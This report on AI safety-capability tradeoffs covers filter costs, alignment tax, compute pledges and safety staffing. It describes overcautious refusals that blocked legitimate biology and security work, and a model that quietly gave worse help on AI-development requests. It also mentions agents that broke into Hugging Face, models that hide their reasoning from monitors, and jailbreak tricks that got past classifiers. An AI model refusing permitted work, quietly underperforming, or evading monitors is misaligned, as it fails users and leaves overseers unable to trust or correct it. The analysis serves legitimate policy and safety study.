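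Suppose three models have capability scores of 40, 60 and 80 and score 50, 65 and 80 on a safety test. Each extra point of capability goes with 0.75 points of safety. A company then releases a model with a capability of 90 that scores 87.5 on the safety test. The company can truthfully call it its safest model ever, but the 7.5-point gain is what the model's capability would predict. If the model had scored 92, the extra 4.5 points would need another explanation, and safety work would be a good candidate. The paper's title is its term for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

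A company accused of this could fairly reply that its customers don't care where the improvement came from. If a stronger model gives fewer false answers because it knows more, they are better off. The close link between the scores could even support the view that safety and capability advance together, but only for what the tests measure. It gives no reason to think a company's safety team contributed anything. The developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would produce some of the same pattern.

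*Safetywashing* proposes that researchers focus on safety goals separable from general capability. Refusing harmful requests seems to be one, since reasoning training made s1.1-32B more capable but also much more likely to answer them. A developer can't count on a refusal score to rise by itself as its models get stronger, so it is more useful for detecting a tradeoff than a score that rises with capability. However, refusal is only a small part of safety.

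### From small open models to commercial ones

Outside researchers mostly study small models because they can download and retrain them. The results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models, which differ in training method as well as size. In 2022, Anthropic found no loss of ability on most tests of a model with 13 billion parameters, while Huang and colleagues found a severe loss in a model with 32 billion. Huang and colleagues used a much cruder method, training the model only to imitate safety examples. They quote DeepSeek's account of its R1 model, which describes a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. That stage aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning all at once. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to this kind of training. A large company's safety training probably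 lowers scores by less than the 31 points in their worst case.

Some of the experiments could also understate how much ability safety training removes. Niu and colleagues began with versions of Llama and Qwen that their makers had already trained for safety. Before the experiment, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to only 7.5 percent of HarmBench requests. The experiment therefore measured how much ability a fairly safe model loses when it is made safer. Any ability Llama 3 had lost in Meta's earlier safety training was already missing from its starting score.

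Refusal tests also have problems. One of the harmful questions that Huang and colleagues give as an example asks for "the f word" in Spanish. A model that declines to answer is scored as safe, but few people would accept a 31-point loss in reasoning for that. Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. After Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on R1-ACT, its answers were 98.4 percent safe on average across three tests, but 40 percent of its answers on a fourth were harmful. No refusal test would show whether a model hides its aims, or what it would do during a long task with nobody watching. Those are the failures that worry people most about advanced systems, and training against them could reduce a model's abilities more or less than training it to refuse does.

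Safety depends partly on how a company offers its model. The Huawei study also tested eight commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and warned about services that let users write the beginning of the model's answer. A user can start the answer as if the model had already agreed to help. Removing that feature would make the service safer without any training, but customers who use it for ordinary work would lose it.

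OpenAI and Anthropic have each compared their own models before and after training on human feedback, OpenAI in the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic in Bai and colleagues' study. These comparisons are better evidence about commercial practice than an experiment with a thousand refusals, but both date from 2022 and concern models far weaker than those the companies sell now. They also measure the effects of that training as a whole, so they don't show how much the refusals alone reduce a model's abilities. Comparing a new model with an older one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 Thinking and o3, doesn't show this either, because the two differ in much more than their safety training.

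A company could get a clearer answer by training two copies of a model identically, but leaving the examples meant to prevent harm out of one copy's training. It would then test both for ability, harmful answers and over-refusal. If the copy trained without those examples scored 84 in mathematics and the other scored 83, the tax on mathematics would be 1 point, however much the rest of the training had added to both scores. The company would have to restrict access to the less safe copy and pay for a second round of training. Huang and colleagues' safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, but a commercial model would need far more computation.

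## What safeguards cost once a model is in use

Safety precautions can have drawbacks once a model is in use, even if that comparison shows that safety training did not reduce the model's abilities at all. Many precautions sit outside the model, in separate programs that check requests and answers and in decisions about who may use it and when. Running a filter doesn't change the model's mathematics score, but it adds to the computing bill each time someone uses the model. Precautions can also make users give up on harmless requests and leave the company without sales for months.

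### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from written rules about which chemistry is acceptable, such as explaining household chemicals, and which is not, such as purifying restricted ones. They used a language model to generate examples of both kinds, then trained two filters on them. One filter checks the user's request, while the other checks the main model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

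Each filter scores how likely a text is to be harmful, and staff choose the score at which to block it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. The researchers tuned an early prototype for security above all, and none of the 113 reports from outside testers showed it answering all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could hardly have sold it.

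For the next version, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on the filters, such as adding no more than half a percentage point of wrongful refusals on one set of everyday conversations. They then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. In effect, they wrote down how they prioritized security and usefulness.

In automated tests, Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get around safeguards, from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters led to 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to answer users, so a company with a fixed number of chips could answer only about 81 percent as many requests. Anthropic later acknowledged that these filters "came with tradeoffs."

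Those results cover only chemical weapons. When the researchers used the improved method with the prototype's rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

### Later versions

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers could get past the first design by scattering a question through computer code or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings." A filter that read the request and the answer together was harder to fool but used 50 percent more computing power.

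They reduced the compute needed by checking most requests with only a small filter. Suppose a large filter uses 3 units of compute per request and a small one uses 1. Running the large filter on 100 requests uses 300 units. If the small filter checks all 100 and passes the 10 most suspicious to the large one, the total falls to 130. In the final version, they replaced the small filter with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run because it applies a simple formula to internal activity that the main model already produces.

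| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test attacks | Refusals per million user requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 730 |
| One filter reading both together | 150 | 8.9 | 380 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 360 |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 500 |

The last system uses less than 4 percent as much computing power as the first. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models, cites an Anthropic estimate that such filtering adds roughly 1 percent to the computing power needed for one of the company's models. This is good evidence that research can shrink a tradeoff.

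The gain in security between the last two systems is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and five in 569,000 on the one before it. At the earlier rate, they would have found about two in the final system's tests, so the difference could easily be chance.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than it appears in the paper's main comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the earlier paper, but their own version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073 percent. Switching to the probe raised refusals by 140 per million. They found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters did, so Anthropic may have saved on chips partly by making the model less useful to scientists.

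### A million harmless requests

If the refusal rate for harmless requests rises by 0.4 percentage points, a million such requests will produce 4,000 more refusals. If each one wastes three minutes, users lose 200 hours.

Suppose the company also receives ten real attacks for every million harmless requests. At the success rates in the first paper, about nine would work without filters, and fewer than one would work with them. The filters therefore prevent about eight successful attacks, and for each one prevented, users face 500 refusals or lose 25 hours. That is worthwhile if an attack could help someone make a nerve agent, but not if it would only reveal what is in a library book, so the refusal rate alone can't show whether the filters are worth using.

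Refusals are also spread unevenly across subjects. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise for questions about chemistry. If 10,000 of the million requests were about chemistry and accounted for 3,000 of the 4,000 refusals, chemists would have 30 percent of their requests refused and other users about 0.1 percent. The company could truthfully report an overall rate of 0.4 percent, although neither group would be refused at that rate.

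The company pays for the extra chips or passes the cost on in its prices. Users go without help when the model refuses a request, while the people the filters protect may never have used the product.

### Blocked biology and security work

The safeguards on Anthropic's later model, Claude Fable 5, were much less selective at launch. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company initially sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Users reported that benign requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

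Anthropic's reason was that its tests had found the model could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Questions about biology are also hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones. Constantin points out that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from snake venom.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 percent fewer switches to the weaker model in the company's tests. Many of the questions that no longer trigger a switch were presumably harmless, including ones about symptoms and lab results, and users had spent two months without the better model's answers to them. Virologists and toxicologists gained less, because the company kept its restrictions on work in those fields that could also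 help an attacker.

Security work has the same problem, since an engineer often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic offers exemptions, but the engineer objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up special arrangements for data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

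InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article on AI refusals in cybersecurity, reports that even verified professionals could send the same request on different days and get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal. Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, said such restrictions push law-abiding researchers toward Chinese models that they can download and run themselves. Another firm, Crowdfense, already does its vulnerability research on its own machines, though partly to keep its discoveries secret.

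Delay matters most during an attack. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post on the blog of Cisco's security group, Talos, argued that restrictive models hamper teams responding to an incident in real time, while attackers face no such constraint. If so, a refusal can reduce safety as well as usefulness. These accounts show that the problem is real but not how common it is, because people whose requests go through rarely write about it.

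Users can't complain about a restriction they don't know exists. Fable 5's system card disclosed that the model would detect requests aimed at developing leading language models and make its help less effective without telling the user. A developer whose harmless request set off this safeguard would have received a worse answer and probably blamed the model. After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff," and promised to make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

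### Delayed and restricted releases

A company can also limit who gets a model or delay selling it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release, and Amodei has said the company held Mythos back for four months. If a new model would stay ahead of its rivals for a year after completion, a four-month delay would use up a third of the time when customers would pay most for it. Selling to a few chosen customers recovers some of the lost revenue, but other customers still have to wait.

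Safeguards interrupted OpenAI's work on its Astra model before the model was ready to sell. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". In cybersecurity, Critical includes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Because OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra, it paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security rules. OpenAI announced the pause on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and Axios also reported it in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

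Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the models' behavior and the safeguards. OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, which was not the model behind the break-in, "may meet" the Critical threshold. The company paused without a settled rating for Astra.

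The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." It gave no overall figure, but it did give an estimate for monitoring. Automated programs now check what its models do with tools during training and testing, and they use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they monitor.

That is far more than the 1 percent or so for Anthropic's latest filters. The two systems do different jobs. A filter checks for a few kinds of forbidden content, while OpenAI's monitors check long sequences of actions for theft, sabotage and attempts to defeat safeguards. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that the overhead of safeguards will keep falling. Researchers cut the overhead of one kind to almost nothing within a year, but by then more capable models needed another kind.

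### Models that stay inside the company

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that any available safeguard would be enough. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026) that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Some people want to keep future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

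The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

When a developer keeps a model internal, the public loses more than the developer does. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, so the company was already benefiting from a model that nobody outside could buy. Withholding a model doesn't remove the danger either. Mills noted that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

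### Release with safeguards or no release

All these drawbacks look different if the company would not have released the model without safeguards. If filters wrongly refuse 4,000 of a million harmless requests, users get 4,000 fewer answers than they would from an unfiltered model, but 996,000 more than if the model had not been released.

The second comparison is right only if the company would have withheld the unfiltered model. OpenAI's framework suggests it would have, although its leaders can reject recommendations from the internal group that advises them on safeguards. OpenAI's conduct is better evidence. It slowed Astra down, and when it later released the model, it monitored all use involving tools, which *Exstill* says took significant computing power. Anthropic similarly sold Fable 5 to the public with filters while restricting the less guarded Mythos 5 to selected customers. In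 both cases, the safeguards probably let the company release a model to the public sooner. A competitor willing to release its model unfiltered would get only the drawbacks of safeguards, because it could release the model just as soon without them.

Filters may also prevent some harm. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, and Anthropic blocked them. The research could also have had legitimate purposes, so Anthropic did not necessarily stop five weapons programs.

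But the argument is strongest for misuse by customers. The researchers Mills spoke to were more worried about models that game their training and hide their reasoning from the programs monitoring them. If a monitor can't detect what a model is doing, paying for more monitoring doesn't make the model safe to release.

There is less reason to think these safeguards win customers. Kahn's business customers mostly valued security for their own data, and a filter meant for attackers could hurt a bank if it stops the bank's engineers from fixing a flaw.

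## Who gets the computing power, staff and time

Chips running a filter or monitor can't also train the next model. Safety research needs chips too, along with researchers and time before a launch, and it rarely brings in revenue of its own. If a company never ranks safety against capability, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that these resources will go to whichever work produces visible results. The best-documented case is OpenAI, which once promised safety research a specific share of its computing power.

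### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast amount of computing power. OpenAI set a goal of solving the problem in four years, and said that during that time it would devote to the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

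Readers understood this promise in different ways. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include chips it had yet to buy. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, said in its newsletter that the team had 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) said the team itself didn't know how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the last year.

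The differences are large for a company that is buying chips quickly. Suppose OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of computing a year in July 2023, and that capacity doubled every year. Over four years, OpenAI would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units to use.

| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
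| 5% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 20 | 1.3% |

OpenAI could have kept the narrowest version of its promise with a fifteenth of the computing power that the widest required. It also didn't promise the chips to the new team alone. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", so chips used elsewhere in the company might have counted. Work on making ChatGPT safer would not have counted, because OpenAI described that work as additional.

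### Refused requests and the end of the team

In May 2024 about six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent. Its quarterly budgets for computing power were far smaller, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had stopped it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

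The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Even if every detail is right, OpenAI could have argued that it hadn't broken its promise. If it had always meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it still had three years to do so.

Leike resigned that month, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Most heads of research teams would like a bigger budget, but Leike's statement carries more weight than the anonymous accounts because he ran the team and signed his name.

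Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted to put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about future ones, and they called for "harmony of safety and capabilities." The parts of their reply that Kahn quoted did not address the 20 percent. Leike had complained about a shortage of chips, and two teams that need the same chips compete for them even if their goals are compatible within a model.

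### Later reorganizations

OpenAI has since rearranged its safety work several times. In September 2024, Altman announced a team called Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam, according to 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026). In a talk that OpenAI (2026) posted in February, Achiam said the role had covered international security, how philanthropies could use AI, and new kinds of risk that safety frameworks might miss. By then he had become the company's "chief futurist", and by July he had left.

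In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both this account and OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now lead these areas, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worried that no single team could see the whole picture any more.

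Splitting up a safety team is weak evidence of a cut in spending. A company can split up a team and give its members more chips than before. It can also keep a team intact but give it too little computing power, as Kahn's sources said OpenAI did with Superalignment.

More safety staff left OpenAI in October. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on its safety team, quit and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI also fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust." The three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*) and said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged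 "breach of trust"*). Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on models in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

These disputes affect what outsiders can learn about how companies divide resources, because most of what they know comes from employees. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, a requirement Altman said he hadn't known about and would fix. If employees stop talking, outsiders will hear fewer complaints about chips, whether or not safety teams are getting more chips.

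### Time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester said this was the time to be "more cautious, not less." OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

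Automation could explain some of the difference. If automated tests did the same work ten times as fast, six months of testing would take about 18 days. The work would have to go 26 times as fast to fit into a week. People also find some problems only by using a model for a long time, as OpenAI's staff did with their long-running model in 2026. But GPT-4 was a much larger step than most new models, so six months may be an unfair standard for an update.

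The 2025 reports are a poor guide to how OpenAI tests models now, because testing practices have changed since then. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed models for safety reasons in 2026. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. In November, the company let four outside organizations begin evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

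Court testimony has also raised the question of whether OpenAI followed its own review process. Murati gave a deposition in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she said Altman was not telling the truth when he told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release. Murati was under oath, but she now runs a competing company.

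KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But Musk's case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding vision to make money, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati. OpenAI had a rule that models must go through review. If Murati is right, the problem was that its chief executive misled her about whether the rule applied, not that the rule was unclear.

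### Figures for staff and spending

Public figures for safety work are scarce, and they measure different things.

| Company | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of computing power (pledged) | Research on controlling superintelligence, but not the safety of current products |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 25 people | Remaining members of Superalignment, but not safety researchers on other teams |
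| OpenAI, 2026 | 20% extra computing power | Monitoring models in training and testing, as a share of the activity monitored |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million | One grant to outside alignment researchers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "A substantial fraction" of its efforts | Studying, addressing and publicizing AI's risks |

The grant went to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI described it as support for independent work outside the leading companies, so it is weak evidence of how much the company spends on its own research. None of these figures measures the share of a company's chips, staff or budget that currently goes to safety, and none covers Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI.

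A company could also get very different figures for safety's share of its staff by changing its definition of safety work. Suppose it has 1,000 technical employees. Thirty study how to control future systems, 70 test and safeguard current models, and 200 train models to be both helpful and harmless. Safety's share is 3 percent if only the first group counts, 10 percent if the first two do, and 30 percent if all three do.

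Headcounts are also becoming less informative. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's AI agents now do the equivalent of more than three days of research for each day the company's researchers work. Two teams of 25 could therefore do very different amounts of work if one had most of the agents. Since agents run on chips, deciding how many each team gets also divides up computing power.

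### Chips from customers or from research

When a company does more safety research, the computing power has to come from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models which use should give it up. The paper keeps the split assumed in Gan's model of racing companies: 50 percent of computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Safety gets 5 of the 55 points that go to research, or 9 percent. A 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which Gan cites, would reserve at least a third of research budgets for safety and ethical use, or about 18 of the 55 points.

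Another 5 points for safety could come from customers, which makes service worse but delays no new capability. If they come from capability research, each point delays the most advanced system by 0.11 months, or a little over two weeks for all five.

A catastrophe in the model means that people permanently lose control of AI. The danger at any moment is:

danger = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

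State risk is the danger of living alongside systems of a given capability, and it builds up with every month spent there. Step risk comes from each advance in capability. S is the amount that safety researchers have learned, and each extra unit cuts the danger to about 37 percent of its previous level. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is:

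P = 1 − e^(−H)

A total of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent, and half that total gives 50 percent.

As in the racing model, slower capability research gives researchers more time to learn but prolongs people's exposure to existing systems. Under Gan's assumptions, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure. Moving 1 percent of the company's chips to safety therefore reduces total danger more if the chips come from capability research than if they come from serving customers.

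But slower research also hurts customers. They wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when the research is finished, though the wait for chips matters only if customers could use them. Gan calls the share of all computing power that customers could use at that point "demand capacity." The next table shows the effect of moving one more percent of the company's chips into safety research when it already has about 15 percent.

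| Source of the chips | Reduction in danger | Loss to customers | Reduction per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if demand capacity is 95% | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if demand capacity is 45% | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Gan's condition for who should give up chips depends on demand capacity, the largest share of the chips that customers could use. If it is below 63.5 percent, as it would be if customers could never use more than their current 45 percent, research should give up chips. If it is above 63.5 percent, customers should, because taking chips from them then reduces more danger for each unit of service lost. At 63.5 percent, the two sources are equally good.

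The baseline result assumes that customers could use the freed chips and may lose services worth 5 percent of what they would have received in the first two years. If the company raises its safety share to 14.8 percent and keeps it there, the modeled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 58 percent. If it instead gives safety more than a third of its chips at the start and gradually cuts that share to 5 percent by the halfway point, the probability falls to 51 percent with the same loss of service. Customers give up less when safety work is done early, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then, and what researchers learn protects people for longer.

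These percentages come from the model and are not estimates of real risk. Gan assumed that the danger ends when the most advanced system is complete. If the danger continues instead, a constant allocation with the same loss of service leaves the probability at 99 percent. The threshold also depends on how much customers value additional computing power. Under one assumption it rises to 178 percent, so research should always give up chips. Under another it falls to 44 percent, so customers should give up chips even if they could never use more than 45 percent of them. Under the baseline valuation, if customers are willing to lose more than about 13 percent of two years' services, research should give up some chips however many customers could use.

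Gan considered a regulator who must decide how to divide chips between safety and capability research before knowing how safety research works. Learning whether safety research also speeds up capability was worth much more to this regulator than learning whether it was unproductive. If it does speed up capability, taking chips from capability research causes less delay than planned, so the regulator could have required more safety research.

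The model makes it harder to infer a company's priorities from its safety share alone. A company could triple that share by giving customers less service, and truthfully say that safety doesn't slow its capability research. A company with a low share may be favoring its customers rather than its next model. Leike's "shiny products" could refer to either the services customers use now or the next model.

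OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 took time from capability research, and its new monitoring took chips as well. The company said it would not bill customers for the monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). But the monitoring still needs chips, so customers could get slower service even if their prices stay the same.

### Why a company might spend little on safety

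When senior executives repeatedly refused Superalignment's requests, OpenAI seems to have been acting on a priority it had settled but not disclosed. Vague priorities could also explain the refusals, since an unclear promise let executives turn down requests without plainly breaking it. But unranked goals usually affect spending by leaving staff to guess what matters, and these executives knew what the team wanted. Kahn's account doesn't give how often they refused other teams. If they turned down nine out of ten requests from everyone, the refusals would be evidence of a chip shortage rather than a low priority for safety.

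Competition could lower safety spending even at a company with clear priorities. Mills cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over five years, and noted that the leading companies must outpace their competitors to profit from that investment. City AM linked OpenAI's shorter tests to its race with Google, Meta and xAI. But competition doesn't fully determine what companies do. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 even though Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

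Executives may also sincerely disagree with their safety researchers about what is dangerous. Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike suggests a disagreement about which safety work to do. If they moved chips from research on future systems to tests of current ones, total safety spending may not have fallen. Executives who thought the danger was distant would probably spend more on safety once they saw evidence that it was close. OpenAI did slow down after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the pause could have had several causes, since by then the company had also been publicly embarrassed and had a written framework that called for safeguards.

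Some safety research needs few chips. OpenAI's grant announcement distinguished conceptual work that outsiders can do from research that depends on advanced models and significant computing power. The Superalignment team's plan needed the most computing power at the end, when there would be an automated researcher to run. That could have justified a small budget in the first year, but it doesn't explain why the team asked for more chips and didn't get them.

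Office politics may also have contributed to the team's shortage of computing power. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, and sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be right if the conflict worsened an existing shortage.

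### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could follow several companies before and after one of them adopts a written rule, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety research. This would be better than only comparing safety budgets at different companies, because a company with clearer priorities might also have more worried executives or a bigger lead. Suppose company A adopts a rule and its safety share rises from 5 to 9 percent, while company B has no rule and its share rises from 5 to 7 percent over the same months. If both face the same rivals and the same news about AI's dangers, those influences could account for 2 points of A's increase and the rule for the other 2.

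Company A's executives might have adopted the rule because they had become more worried, and that worry could have raised spending even without the rule. Asking executives at both companies to record their estimates of the risk beforehand would help check this. Studying a rule that a government imposed on some companies but not others would be a better test, because the companies would not have chosen it.

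Records of teams' requests for chips would reveal more than their budgets do. A safety team that gets everything it asks for and still uses few chips probably doesn't need many. If executives approve 60 percent of requests from capability teams but only 20 percent from safety teams, researchers could study when the 40-point gap changes. Competition would be a likely cause if the gap widened whenever a rival released a strong model. If it narrowed after a frightening test result, executives' beliefs about risk would matter more. If it narrowed only when the company put its priorities in writing, the earlier vagueness probably caused part of it. A company that budgets computing power every quarter, as OpenAI did, should already have most of these records, but outsiders would need something like audited reports of computing use to see them.

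## Why admitting a tradeoff can be costly

Audited reports of computing use would show how much safety research a company gave up to build its next model, and that figure could anger critics. Psychologists have found that people think worse of a decision-maker just for hesitating between a life and a sum of money. In one experiment, mock jurors punished a carmaker more heavily when it had weighed lives against money in writing. An executive who expects this reaction has a reason to deny a tradeoff even when it plainly exists.

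### Comparisons that people refuse to make

Some comparisons are hard only because people have no practice at them. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, were more interested in comparisons that people reject because making them seems corrupt. In these cases, they write, "to compare is to destroy." If a father names a price for his child, most people will conclude that he isn't a proper father, even if the price is enormous and he never sells.

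Fiske and Tetlock's explanation starts from four ways people organize their dealings with each other. In communal sharing, people give what they can and take what they need, as families do. In authority ranking, they defer to rank. In equality matching, they keep things even, for example by taking turns. In market pricing, they exchange things at a rate. A son who asks his mother for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner is applying market pricing to a communal meal, and she will be hurt. Fiske and Tetlock expected people to be angriest when someone puts a market price on things they believe belong to communal sharing, such as a person's body or most basic needs.

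A sacred value is one that people say must not be exchanged for any amount of money or convenience. Weighing a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as money, is a taboo tradeoff. Weighing one sacred value against another, such as one life against another, is a tragic tradeoff. A routine tradeoff involves only ordinary values, such as choosing between a bigger house and a cheaper one, and people generally accept it.

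People make taboo tradeoffs all the time without saying so. Few parents spend everything they own on their children's safety. Officials can't avoid these tradeoffs either. Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials escape blame by leaving the decision to a committee that hardly anyone has heard of, or by hiding it behind a vague appeal to shared values. One of their examples is a workplace-safety agency that would never "put a price tag on life" but accepts some deaths to spare businesses the cost of stricter rules.

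Officials also put decisions off. Fiske and Tetlock recount a 1994 experiment in which people playing drug regulators had to decide whether to allow a banned drug that would save 300, 600 or 900 people but kill 100 or 300 others through side effects. Many more participants wanted to wait a year or hand the decision to another agency when they expected to answer for it publicly. They wanted to wait even though the researchers had told them that a safer drug would almost certainly not appear in that time.

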